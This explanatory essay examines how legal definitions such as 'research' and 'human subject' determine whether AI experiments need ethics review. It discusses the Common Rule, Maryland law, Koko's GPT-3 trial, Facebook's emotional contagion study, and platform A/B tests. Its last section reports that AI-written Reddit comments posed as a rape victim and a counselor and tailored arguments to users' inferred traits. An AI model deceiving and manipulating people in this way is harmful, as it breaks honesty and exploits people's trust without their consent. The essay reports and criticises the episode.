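# How the words used for AI development activities decide which oversight rules apply

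## Why the name of an activity can change the rules

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) do much of their work on people, or on things that people have written. They train models on text and conversations, pay workers to grade answers, and try new versions on customers and measure how they react. Under several bodies of law, a company may need approval from an ethics committee, consent from the people involved, a legal ground for using their data, or documented evidence that its product is safe. Which of these it needs depends on the legal definitions of ordinary words such as "research", "testing", "deploy" and "modification". Developers use the same words every day, often in a different sense.

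### How a rule comes to apply

A statute usually has a trigger definition, which identifies its subject, and further provisions that attach duties to that subject. The duties apply if the facts of a case meet the definition, even if nobody involved had the statute in mind. If the facts narrowly miss it, that statute imposes no duties, though another might.

British sales tax on cakes and biscuits is a low-stakes example of how a name can decide which rule applies. A cake is taxed at a zero rate even if it is covered in chocolate, but a biscuit is taxed at the standard rate if any part of it is covered in chocolate or something similar in taste and appearance. *VAT Food*, an internal manual of the British tax authority, HMRC, says that neither "cake" nor "biscuit" has a generally accepted definition, but that the difference is usually clear in practice.

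It was unclear whether the Jaffa Cake, a small disc of sponge with orange jelly and chocolate on top, was a cake or a biscuit for tax purposes. Customs officials had accepted it as a cake since the tax began, with misgivings, but then reviewed the matter and ruled that it was a biscuit. The manufacturer, United Biscuits, appealed and won. By HMRC's account, the tribunal gave the product's name little weight. It looked at the ingredients, a mixture of egg, flour and sugar that fills with air as it cooks, as in a traditional sponge. It noted that the mixture was a thin batter, whereas a biscuit would need a thicker dough, and it considered whether the result was soft like a cake.

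That dispute involved three things that people easily confuse. "Jaffa Cake" is a label, a maker's name for its own product. "Biscuit" is a term in the trigger definition, and the tax depends on it. When the tribunal examined batter and texture, it applied a functional test. This is a legal test that looks at what a thing is, or at what somebody did and why, regardless of the name used. In AI development, the labels are phrases like "A/B test" and "research preview". A regulator who applies a functional test to an "A/B test" will want to know who received what, what the company measured, and how it planned to use the results.

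A label can match the statute's term without settling the case. In *Ferrero UK Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), the First-tier Tribunal considered the Nutella Biscuit, whose name includes the statutory word "biscuit". The parties disputed another part of the definition, whether a chocolate-like product "partly covered" the biscuit. The tribunal decided that it did not, and Ferrero won its appeal.

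Statutory definitions can also differ widely from common speech. In the Canadian Criminal Code, "cattle" includes horses, mules, pigs, sheep and goats. Department of Justice Canada warns people who draft laws against such definitions as a matter of style, but this one is still binding, so a person who steals a goat in Canada can be charged with cattle theft. Open Casebook's *Exercise*, a teaching text for law students, cautions that a term which seems obvious may be defined in a different statute, and that this can change who wins a case.

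A definition in one law does not automatically apply in another. LegiSource's *What Do You Mean By That?*, a guide to reading statutes, says that a definition normally opens by stating which part of the law it covers and almost always includes an exception for cases where the context requires another meaning. The same activity can therefore be "research" under one statute but not under another, without contradiction. When a statute leaves a word undefined, judges often start with its ordinary meaning and may consult a dictionary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation*.

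Labels still matter, though. Some definitions that trigger oversight depend on intention, and what a company called its product is evidence of what it intended. The developer is also normally the first to apply the definition to its own work, and often no one else does. If an engineer files a project as a "product test" and the company's ethics form is only for "research", the project may never reach anyone who would check what the work involves. In practice, the label then determines the outcome, even where a court would have given it no weight.

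### A new word with the old definition

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order is an unusually clear example of changing a label without changing the definition that triggers the rules.

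Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the technology industry typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. The order instead defines Super Intelligence as whatever already counts as artificial intelligence under title 15 of the U.S. Code. The *Definitions* section of that title describes a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A program that ranks loan applications fits that description, so it counts as Super Intelligence under the order.

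Lawyers who read the order agreed that it does not immediately change existing law. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, calls the change linguistic and notes that nobody has to rewrite existing regulations or contracts. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), writes that federal law will cover the same range of technologies unless Congress amends the statutes.

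The new name cannot by itself change which systems federal law covers, but Congress could do so by changing the legal definition. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence, along with possible changes to the definition of AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) gives the deadline as 28 November.

Meanwhile, both "artificial intelligence" and "Super Intelligence" are in use. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Federal agencies are inconsistent. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a project as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. Dickey expects the practical difficulty to be managing two terms that refer to the same systems in some settings but perhaps not in all.

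Using "SI" instead of "AI" does not change any of the duties in NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence*, guidance for scientists at the National Institutes of Health, the main US agency for medical research. The guidance already uses "SI" throughout, but whether a study needs ethics review depends entirely on older definitions. Review is necessary if the work is human subjects research under the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with people, or a clinical investigation under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations.

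A project that uses de-identified data may or may not need review, depending on whether the Common Rule definition or the FDA definition governs it. The Common Rule definition leaves out research that uses only data stripped of identifying details. The FDA regulations make no such distinction. NIH explains that, under them, a project that trains a model on human data to detect who may develop a disease needs review even if nobody could tell whose data it was.

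### The activities in plain words

Developers use their terms fairly consistently, though usage varies from company to company. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over a very large body of examples until its outputs come close to the ones the developer wants. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data or feedback, usually on a much smaller scale, to change how the model behaves or make it better at some task.

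Evaluation means measuring what a model can do or how it behaves. Often this involves a fixed set of questions and a scoring method, and no members of the public take part. It can also mean asking people to use the model and recording what happens to them. In red-teaming, people try to make the system fail or behave harmfully to find its weaknesses before others do. Developers also use other AI models for this.

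An A/B test randomly assigns a product's users to one of two versions and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is probably due to the versions. Users often do not know they are in a test.

Internal use means that a developer uses its own model within the company, for instance to write software, without making it available to others. Release happens when the developer makes the model available to others through an app, an API for other companies' software, or downloadable weights.

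These activities overlap. An A/B test is an evaluation, but it is also a release of some kind for the users who receive the new version. The transcripts of a red-teaming exercise can become fine-tuning data the following week. An engineer who writes code with an unreleased model and reports its mistakes is both using it and testing it. A definition that treats "testing" and "use" as separate stages will be hard to apply to all of these cases.

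### Four kinds of oversight

Research-ethics review takes place before a study starts and protects the people whom researchers study. In the United States, the main instrument is the Common Rule, which governs research that federal agencies support. An institutional review board (IRB) must approve the research plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Researchers must normally obtain informed consent, which includes explaining the purpose, procedures and risks. The board can waive consent under certain conditions, including that the study poses no more than minimal risk. The policy applies only to projects that meet its separate definitions of "research" and "human subject".

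Data protection law governs what organizations do with information about identifiable people, in a study or anywhere else. The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It requires organizations to have a legal basis for using personal data and to tell people what they are doing with it, and it limits reusing the data for new purposes. These duties last as long as the organization holds the data.

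Product-safety law covers what a company supplies. It can require the company to assess risks, keep technical records, and correct or withdraw a dangerous product. The EU's AI Act applies much of this approach to AI systems, and older product laws can also cover software. US law, as NIH quotes it, treats a product as a medical device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", among other purposes. This is one of the definitions that depend on intention. A weight-management app falls outside it if the app doesn't refer to a disease or claim to diagnose or treat one, so the developer's description of its own product can determine whether it counts as a medical device.

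Consumer protection law deals with how businesses treat their customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and EU countries have comparable rules. A company generally needs no permission in advance, but it can face action later if it misled people about what it was selling or what it would do with their information.

The four kinds of oversight apply independently, so a single project can fall under all of them or almost none, depending on the facts.

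### The warmer chatbot

Suppose a company runs a popular chatbot, and its designers suspect that a warmer tone would make users feel better after a chat. They rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and for two weeks a random half of users get the warmer version while the rest keep the old one. After each chat, the app asks users to rate their mood from one to five. The group with the warmer version reports better moods. The company then fine-tunes the model on the chats from those two weeks, so that the warmth no longer depends on the instructions, and releases the new model to everyone.

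The company has to name each of these steps in its planning documents, privacy policy and public announcements, and it has many names to choose from.

| What the company does | Names it could honestly use |
|---|---|
| Gives a random half of its users the warmer version for two weeks | A/B test, experiment, randomized trial, beta, partial rollout, deployment |
| Compares the two groups' mood ratings | Product analytics, customer survey, quality check, evaluation, well-being study, research |
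| Fine-tunes the model on users' chats | Training, improving the service, personalizing the tone, model development, maintenance, modification |
| Releases the result to everybody | Update, launch, deployment, new model, research preview |

Every name in the right-hand column is defensible because it describes a real feature of the step. "A/B test" describes the method. "Well-being study" describes what the company wanted to find out, and "quality check" describes the same comparison from the product team's point of view. "Beta" describes how finished the thing was. The company could call the same step an "experiment" among its data scientists, "improving the service" in the privacy policy, and "research" if it later wants to publish the mood ratings in a journal.

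The definitions that trigger oversight rules also depend on features of the activity, such as the purpose of the work, whether the data identify anyone, who paid, or whether a customer has received the product. The company may have had different features in mind when it chose the name.

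## What counts as "research" on people in the United States

Five questions determine whether the Common Rule governs a project like the warmer-chatbot experiment. Does the rule cover the institution? Is the project research? Does it involve human subjects? Does an exemption apply? If not, can the review board waive consent? The rule usually doesn't cover a company that pays for its own experiments, so the other four questions usually don't arise.

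### Who the rule covers

The rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, provided that agency has adopted the rule. *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a working copy from the Department of Health and Human Services, defines an institution as any public or private entity, so the rule can apply to companies. But it applies to them only when a federal agency is involved, usually by funding the research. A company with a federal grant to study how people respond to its chatbot will need an IRB's approval unless the study is exempt. It normally won't need approval if it pays for the study itself, as Facebook did for its 2012 experiment on users' news feeds.

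An institution can also bring itself under the rule. Before it does federally supported research, it must promise in writing to comply, usually in a Federalwide Assurance (FWA). In its FAQ on quality improvement in health care, HHS treats research as covered if HHS conducts or supports it, or if an FWA covers it for some other reason. A university's FWA can therefore extend to studies the university funds itself. A software company without federal grants has little reason to file an FWA.

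The main penalty is also financial. An agency can suspend or end its support for a project if the institution has materially failed to comply. It can also count an applicant's past failures to protect research subjects against later applications, even if no federal rule covered the earlier research. Neither power has much effect on a company that never applies for federal money.

In 2015 the government proposed extending the rule to clinical trials that were then unregulated, but it dropped the idea from the final version in 2017. HHS explained that commenters had found the definition of "clinical trial" too expansive and that the proposal needed more thought. The final rule kept the broad definition, which covers any study that assigns people to an intervention to evaluate the effects on "biomedical or behavioral health-related outcomes". A test of whether a chatbot's tone improves people's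 mood could plausibly count. But the definition's only consequence now is that researchers with federal support must post a consent form online.

### What "designed to" means

The Common Rule defines research as "a systematic investigation, including research development, testing, and evaluation," that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". AI developers routinely use the terms "testing" and "evaluation", but these labels neither exempt a project from the definition nor are enough to bring it within it. An engineer who systematically checks whether a chatbot crashes on long messages, only in order to fix it, is testing the chatbot, but the work isn't designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

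The key words in the definition are "designed to", which refer to what the people who planned the project wanted to learn. A study of human behavior that finds nothing is still research, while a routine product check that happens to reveal something about human psychology probably isn't. An activity that meets the definition is research even if it belongs to a program that nobody calls or considers research.

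The regulation does not define "generalizable knowledge." In *QA/QI vs. Research* (2026), a guide for people planning projects at NIH, the agency's IRB office interprets the phrase as knowledge that extends beyond the institutions running the project.

The phrase "generalizable knowledge" appears in the Belmont Report of 1979, a statement of ethical principles that became a foundation of the Common Rule. Congress created a national commission in 1974 and told it, among other things, to consider the boundary between research and the routine practice of medicine. The commission's report, reprinted in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, defines "practice" as an intervention "designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client" and that has a reasonable expectation of success. It describes research as an activity that tests a hypothesis and allows people to draw conclusions,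 and so contributes to generalizable knowledge.

A doctor who tries something new on a patient is not doing research merely because the treatment is "experimental". The commission did want doctors to formally study radically new procedures at an early stage. Its general rule was that any element of research in an activity is enough to require review, even if the activity also involves practice. The commission's work still carries legal weight because agency heads, who have the final say on whether the Common Rule covers an activity, must exercise that judgment consistently with its Belmont Report.

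The commission was thinking of clinicians and their patients, and product development fits neither of its categories well. A company that makes its chatbot warmer isn't acting solely for the well-being of an individual user. It also may only want to know which version its customers prefer, rather than to establish anything about people in general.

The closest official analogy to a product experiment is the HHS guidance on hospitals that try to improve their own care. Under that guidance, a hospital isn't doing research if it introduces a procedure known to reduce prescription errors and then checks its records to see whether errors have fallen. If a hospital instead introduces an untested treatment, partly to improve care and partly to gather scientific evidence about how well the treatment works, the project may be both quality improvement and research.

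The government also considered declaring certain kinds of quality improvement and program improvement "not research", but it dropped both proposals in 2017 because commenters feared they would cause more confusion. The rule does list four activities that are not research: journalism and historical scholarship about particular individuals, public health surveillance, criminal justice work, and national security operations. Commercial product testing isn't on the list, so a company in a covered project can't avoid the rule by describing its testing as "improving the service".

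The NIH guide doesn't quite settle whether A/B tests are research. It classifies a project as research if the project compares interventions by deliberately giving them to some patients or providers and not to others, through randomization or some other process. Applied to software, that would make nearly every A/B test research. But the guide also puts great weight on purpose, and a company testing which of two buttons its customers click wants very local knowledge. The guide cautions that a project's method doesn't necessarily distinguish research from quality improvement. It was written for a medical agency, where giving patients different care can carry risks that changing a button doesn't. For a technology company, random assignment seems a good reason to look closely at a test's purpose, rather than proof that the test is research.

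### Why people ask about publication

In practice, people often replace the question about generalizable knowledge with a simpler one, whether the team intends to publish. This is partly reasonable, because authors who submit an article usually think readers elsewhere can use their findings, which is close to what "generalizable" means. Many journals also ask about IRB review before they accept an article, according to Advarra's *Quality Improvement Project vs Human Subject Research*, a blog post from a company that provides review boards. This reinforces the habit, because a team that expects the question has a practical reason to seek review at the start.

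HHS does not use intent to publish as the test for whether an activity is research. People publish accounts of many activities that aren't research, simply because others may be interested, and a project can be research even if nobody intends to publish the results. Such a test would also have the perverse effect of requiring review of a company's experiment on its users if the company planned to share the findings, but not if it planned to keep them to itself.

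Advarra advises people with a quality improvement project to tell the journal plainly that it is not research and to avoid the word "research" when they describe it. This advice is reasonable if the project isn't research, but the same wording would be just as useful to someone whose project is, and an editor may have little other information to judge by.

### When a person becomes a human subject

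A living person is a human subject if an investigator doing research obtains information about them through intervention or interaction and then uses it. "Intervention" includes manipulating the person's environment for research purposes, and "interaction" includes communication. A person is also a human subject if the investigator obtains, uses, analyzes or generates identifiable private information about them, even without any contact.

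Anonymity therefore helps less than developers may expect. A team that receives old chat logs and can't readily tell who wrote them is not studying human subjects. But if a team changes what users see and then studies their reactions, those users are human subjects even if the team never learns their names.

For logs that do identify people, the next issue is whether the information is private. Information is private if someone provided it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it won't become public, as with a medical record. A user's conversation with a chatbot about their marriage seems to qualify, but a public post on the subject probably would not.

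### Exemptions and waivers

Even research with human subjects may be exempt from most of the rule. Three of the eight exempt categories matter most for AI development.

The exemption for surveys, interviews and observation of public behavior applies if the investigators record the information without identifying anyone, or if disclosure could not reasonably harm the people involved. If neither is true, the study can still qualify after a limited IRB review of its privacy protections. Asking volunteers what they think of a chatbot would often qualify for this exemption.

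The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" covers brief, harmless and painless experiments on adults, such as having them play an online game. Researchers must have no reason to think participants will find the experience offensive or embarrassing. Participants must agree in advance, and the same conditions about identity, harm or limited review apply. Researchers can mislead participants about the purpose only if the participants have agreed beforehand to be misled or kept unaware. An ordinary A/B test does not qualify, because its users don't know it is happening and so haven't agreed to take part.

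The exemption for secondary research applies to information collected for another purpose if that information is publicly available. It also applies if the investigators record the information in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, don't contact the people it describes and don't try to re-identify them.

If no exemption fits, an IRB can still waive consent, but it must find and document that several conditions hold:

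- The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations.
- The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver.
- If the study uses identifiable information, the researchers could not practicably do it with information that doesn't identify people.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
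- Whenever appropriate, the participants will receive additional information afterwards.

The board can also approve an altered form of consent that leaves out some of the usual information, under the same conditions. Research that receives a waiver of consent still needs review, because the board grants the waiver.

### Is training a model research?

Much AI development uses only data that people have left behind, without experimenting on users. Some argue that this isn't research because the developers collect the data just to train an algorithm or validate it (check that it works), which produces a tool rather than generalizable knowledge.

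The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advises the head of HHS, answered this argument in October 2022 in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*. The committee accepted the argument only for an algorithm that will be used only on the original dataset. If the developers intend the tool for a broader community, or for data not yet collected, the committee considered their work directly akin to developing a diagnostic test. A laboratory needs research participants for such a test because it has to develop the test on some people in order to use it on others. SACHRP concluded that AI tools should have the same degree of regulatory oversight. The committee added this passage after July 2022; the version it approved that month, which HHS also keeps online, does not contain it.

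Taken literally, the position covers nearly every commercial model, since developers train models to use them on new data. A developer could reply that the committee has confused two meanings of "generalize". A model generalizes if it performs well on new inputs, whereas knowledge generalizes if a finding holds for other people. A company might build a model that performs well on new inputs without learning anything about people that it could put into words. This reply is somewhat convincing for a model trained to write better emails, but much weaker for validation. Someone who measures how accurately a model detects cancer in one group of patients, and then relies on that figure for future patients, is making a claim about those future patients.

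The position has limited practical effect. SACHRP only gives advice, and the policy it was interpreting still applies only where there is federal involvement. The committee also expected most AI work to be exempt even where the policy applies. The data often come from public sources, or from records that the investigators keep in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone, and either is enough for the secondary research exemption. Another exemption covers some health data that federal privacy law already regulates.

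SACHRP thought that whatever remained would probably count as minimal risk, because the collection and use of data has become a "ubiquitous reality of everyday life". It would then very likely qualify for a waiver of consent. This reasoning is somewhat circular, because minimal risk is judged against daily life, so the more data companies collect about people, the less risky it looks for researchers to do the same.

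SACHRP described much AI research as compliant "but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants' rights and welfare, because the exemptions date from before large-scale AI. It was concerned that someone who combines several datasets may be able to identify people whom no single dataset identifies. The Common Rule requires agencies to review the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, and SACHRP called this review overdue. The committee was also concerned about harm to groups. IRBs are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, so most would leave out the harm that a biased model might later do to people who were never in the dataset.

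The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees the rule, does not appear to have issued guidance on AI since then. It held a workshop in 2024 at which invited speakers gave their own views, summarized in OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024). Iris Jenkins of Virginia Tech described a project that trains an algorithm on de-identified data to predict how much people eat while watching television. Jenkins considered the project a systematic investigation but expected the researchers to reply that they were simply trying to train their algorithm, an argument SACHRP had answered two years earlier.

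Jenkins also imagined researchers who start with identifiable data, remove the identifying details themselves, and argue that their study is not "about" any person. SACHRP had rejected this reading of "about whom" in 2022, as a complication the regulation was never meant to have. Jenkins suspected that IRBs treat such cases inconsistently. At the same event, Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind observed that IRBs review surprisingly few of the AI research projects that involve participants.

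In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed as an open issue whether the Common Rule should apply to secondary research that uses identifiable private information to develop AI.

### Maryland removes the funding condition

The Common Rule leaves in place any state law that gives research subjects more protection. Maryland passed such a law in 2002, after a scandal over a study of children and lead exposure at the Kennedy Krieger Institute. Parents sued, saying the researchers had not warned them about the lead or adequately explained the risks. In 2001, Maryland's highest court ruled on investigators' duties to their subjects and criticized IRBs. Later that year, an assistant attorney general, Jack Schwartz, recommended that legislators look into covering research groups with no federal ties, according to Capital News Service's *Child Research Not Threatened by Court Ruling,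 Groups Assure Maryland Legislature* (2001).

The resulting statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, provides that a person "may not conduct research using a human subject" except in accordance with the federal regulations. This applies to all such research, despite any federal provision that limits the regulations to certain research. The Maryland Attorney General describes the law as applying the federal rules to all research conducted in the state, whoever pays for it. The law also lets anyone request the minutes of an IRB's meetings, with confidential material removed.

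Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* quotes definitions showing that "research" and "human subject" keep their federal meanings in Maryland. The state's rules therefore apply to research on human subjects regardless of who funds it. Whether the federal exemptions still apply is less certain. They are part of the federal regulations, so a company that relies on one would seem to comply with those regulations. But an exemption also limits which research the regulations cover, and a strict reader could argue that Maryland overrides that limit. The Attorney General's summary mentions only funding, which favors the view that the exemptions still apply.

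Maryland's Attorney General can ask a court to stop unlawful research. Under the 2005 text reproduced in Justia's *Maryland Health*, the office may not duplicate a federal agency's enforcement, or sue if a federal agency has decided an investigation is unwarranted. Those limits should matter less for a privately funded experiment, which federal research regulators usually have no reason to examine. Location is a bigger problem, because if a California company runs an online experiment on users nationwide, including some in Maryland, lawyers could argue at length about whether it has conducted research in Maryland.

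### Koko's trial of GPT-3

In January 2023 Rob Morris, a co-founder of the online peer-support service Koko, announced on Twitter that about 4,000 people had received emotional support written with the help of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The model drafted replies, and human helpers chose whether to use them. Morris reported that people rated these messages more highly than messages written by humans alone, and that response times fell by half. But Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped write them.

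Critics asked about ethics review and informed consent. Morris answered that the work would be exempt because the helpers could ignore the model's suggestions, the data were anonymous, and Koko had no plan to publish. Morris later added that the feature was opt-in and that everyone knew about it while it ran.

If Koko had no federal support for the trial and no assurance that covered it, Morris was probably right that the federal consent rules didn't apply, but most of the reasons given don't support that conclusion. Helpers could ignore a draft, but that doesn't change the position of the person in distress who received it. People whose data are anonymous still count as human subjects if the investigators intervened in what they received and studied their ratings. The lack of a plan to publish isn't enough to show that a trial isn't research, and Morris publicly announced a comparison between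 machine-assisted and human messages.

"Exempt" is also a misleading word here. In the Common Rule, it describes research that falls into one of the listed categories. The one most likely to apply, benign behavioral interventions, requires participants to agree in advance, and critics disputed whether the people receiving the messages had done so. An IRB could reasonably have decided that the trial was research, and Koko could just as reasonably have argued that it was trying out a feature for its own service. If the Common Rule did not cover Koko, nobody had to decide which description was right.

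### The warmer chatbot at a company and at a university

Suppose two organizations run the warmer-chatbot experiment. One is a company using its own money. The other is a university team with a federal grant that wants to learn whether a warmer tone improves people's mood. Neither tells its users about the experiment.

| Question | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule cover the institution? | No, unless it has promised to comply | Yes, because of the grant |
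| Is the project research? | Arguable; it depends on whether the company wants to learn about people or only about its product | Yes; the team wants a finding about people in general |
| Are there human subjects? | Yes; the company changes what users see and studies their reactions | Yes, for the same reason |
| Is it exempt? | No; users have not agreed in advance | No, for the same reason |
| Can a board waive consent? | Possibly, but the company has no duty to ask one | Possibly, if the board finds that all the conditions hold |

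Only the first row matters for the company. The university team has to persuade an IRB to grant a waiver, and the hardest condition to meet may be that the study isn't practicable without one. A chatbot can easily show a consent screen, so the team would have to argue that the screen would distort the results, perhaps because users who expect a warmer tone would rate their mood differently. The board would also want to know what happens to users who turn to the chatbot in a crisis, since that affects whether the risk is minimal.

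The team could make review easier by recruiting adults and telling them that the chatbot's style may vary and that they won't know the study's purpose until it ends. If participants agree to this, the experiment might qualify as a benign behavioral intervention, as long as the board accepts that two weeks is "brief".

On SACHRP's reasoning, fine-tuning a model on the chats is research in its own right, because the new model is meant for future users. If the university team does the fine-tuning itself, the board will expect the study plan to include it. A separate team would have no human subjects if it received the chats in a form that didn't readily identify anyone, although people reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation and it is hard to remove every clue.

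In Maryland, the company's first answer would change to yes, and the case would then depend largely on the second row. The state would need evidence of what the company wanted to learn, and the company's planning documents are the natural place to look. If the product team called the comparison a "quality check" and the data scientists called it a "well-being study", each side could cite a document that supported its case.

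## A/B tests and experiments on platform users

The warmer-chatbot experiment is hypothetical, but companies routinely run similar tests, and a few have caused public scandals. The cases differ in who ran the test, what they called it, and whether anyone outside the team looked at the plan beforehand.

### How an A/B test works

*The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical test at an imaginary social network that has a new algorithm for ordering posts. The team picks a business goal, such as more advertising revenue, and a measurable proxy for it, such as how often users "like" posts. It calculates how many users it needs to detect a difference. Software then randomly assigns users to the old algorithm (A, the control) or the new one (B, the treatment). At the end, the team subtracts the control group's average number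 of likes from the treatment group's to estimate the average treatment effect.

The random assignment makes this an experiment. If the network switched everyone to the new algorithm in December and likes went up, Christmas might be the cause. If it let users choose, those who chose the new version might already be keener users. Randomly assigned groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. Drug trials use random assignment for the same reason, and an A/B test has the same method as a randomized controlled trial.

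Polonioli and colleagues write that company experiments occasionally get an internal review and rarely get an ethics review. This seems fine for many tests. For example, Google once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that made users most likely to click on ads, according to KevinMD (2014), a medical blog. But a test comparing two blues can have the same design as one comparing two ways to answer a suicidal user, so the name "A/B test" doesn't indicate how much a test could hurt anyone.

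### Facebook's study of emotional contagion

From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. The feed already left out many posts, because people's friends write more than anyone can read. During the experiment, it also filtered posts by their emotional content. Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words.

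Whenever users in one group loaded their feed, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out. Another group lost negative posts in the same way. Each group had its own control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. Two control groups were needed because 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one, so the two filters removed different shares of the feed. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages.

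Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2014, as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. They measured the words that users wrote in their own posts during the week. When the feed showed fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it showed fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations, which is very small. People also wrote about 3% less when the filter removed positive posts.

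These figures may not measure mood. Someone whose friends sound gloomy may hold back a cheerful post out of tact, without feeling any worse.

The article describes the experiment both as one of the tests Facebook runs to learn which posts users find engaging and as the first experimental evidence of emotional contagion on this scale. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second fits the Common Rule's definition of research, which covers work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

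Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, relied on something close to the first. The authors told PNAS that Cornell's IRB had placed the project outside its research-protection program because Facebook conducted the experiment "for internal purposes", and Cornell later confirmed this. Yet the article credits all three authors, including the two from Cornell, with designing the research, and only Kramer, who worked at Facebook, with performing it. A correction added that Guillory was a Cornell graduate student at the time of the study.

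The authors gave the journal another description. Susan Fiske, who edited the paper, told a journalist at The Atlantic that their revision letter mentioned Cornell's approval for a "pre-existing dataset". Retraction Watch, which reports on problems in published research, quoted her remarks. Fiske took the phrase to mean data that already existed when the authors applied to the board. A board that sees only a finished dataset has no reason to ask whether it was acceptable to collect the data.

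Critics objected that users had consented only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outsider had meaningfully reviewed the ethics, according to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*. The article reporting the experiment had claimed that agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy constituted informed consent. Verma, the editor-in-chief of PNAS, responded for the journal in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. The journal's policy is to follow the Common Rule, but Verma noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow it, and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

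Facebook and Kramer both apologized. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, read the apologies as a sign that the backlash had surprised the company, the researchers and the journal.

In September 2014, two law professors at the University of Maryland, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, asked the state's attorney general to act against Facebook and the dating site OkCupid under Maryland's research law, which applies regardless of who funds the research. The case against Facebook looks fairly strong because the company changed what people saw, studied their reactions, and helped publish a general finding about human emotion. Facebook could have replied that it designed the test to improve its feed and that the scientific article came later, but no court ever ruled on the point.

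KevinMD argued that there would have been no controversy if Facebook had wanted only to learn how to manipulate its users' emotions for its own purposes. The company got into trouble because it tried to answer a scientific question and published the results. A cautious executive could conclude that it is safer to keep running tests without publishing the results.

### OkCupid and LinkedIn

In a July 2014 blog post titled *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, OkCupid co-founder Christian Rudder openly called the site's tests on users experiments. The site had briefly told some pairs of users that they were good matches when its algorithm predicted the opposite. OkCupid wanted to know whether the algorithm worked, or whether people got along because the site had told them they would.

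The site had to lie to its users to find that out, though most of them would probably like to know it too. Patients in a drug trial may also receive a placebo, but they know this is possible when they enroll.

LinkedIn ran much larger tests without telling users anything false. Over five years, it tested variations of its algorithm for suggesting new contacts on about 20 million people. Some saw more distant acquaintances, while others saw more people with whom they already shared many contacts. The results, published in *Science* in 2022, showed that fairly distant acquaintances were more useful for finding a new job than close ones.

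Polonioli and colleagues count these LinkedIn tests, along with Facebook's, among the most ethically significant on social networks. The stakes were arguably higher than in Facebook's tests, because some users may have missed out on a job. But LinkedIn has to suggest contacts by some rule, and nobody knew which rule was best before the tests.

### AI comments on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers connected with the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. The 1,783 comments received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

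The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) clearly describes research rather than product development, with "Large-Scale Online Field Experiment" in its subtitle. In one version of the method, a model inferred a user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and another model used those inferences to tailor its argument. The researchers found the AI three to six times as persuasive as humans, according to *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, an interview in the Swiss research magazine *Horizons*.

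The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025. Their post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), listed some of the characters the AI had played, including a rape victim, a trauma counselor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers admitted breaking that rule but argued the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

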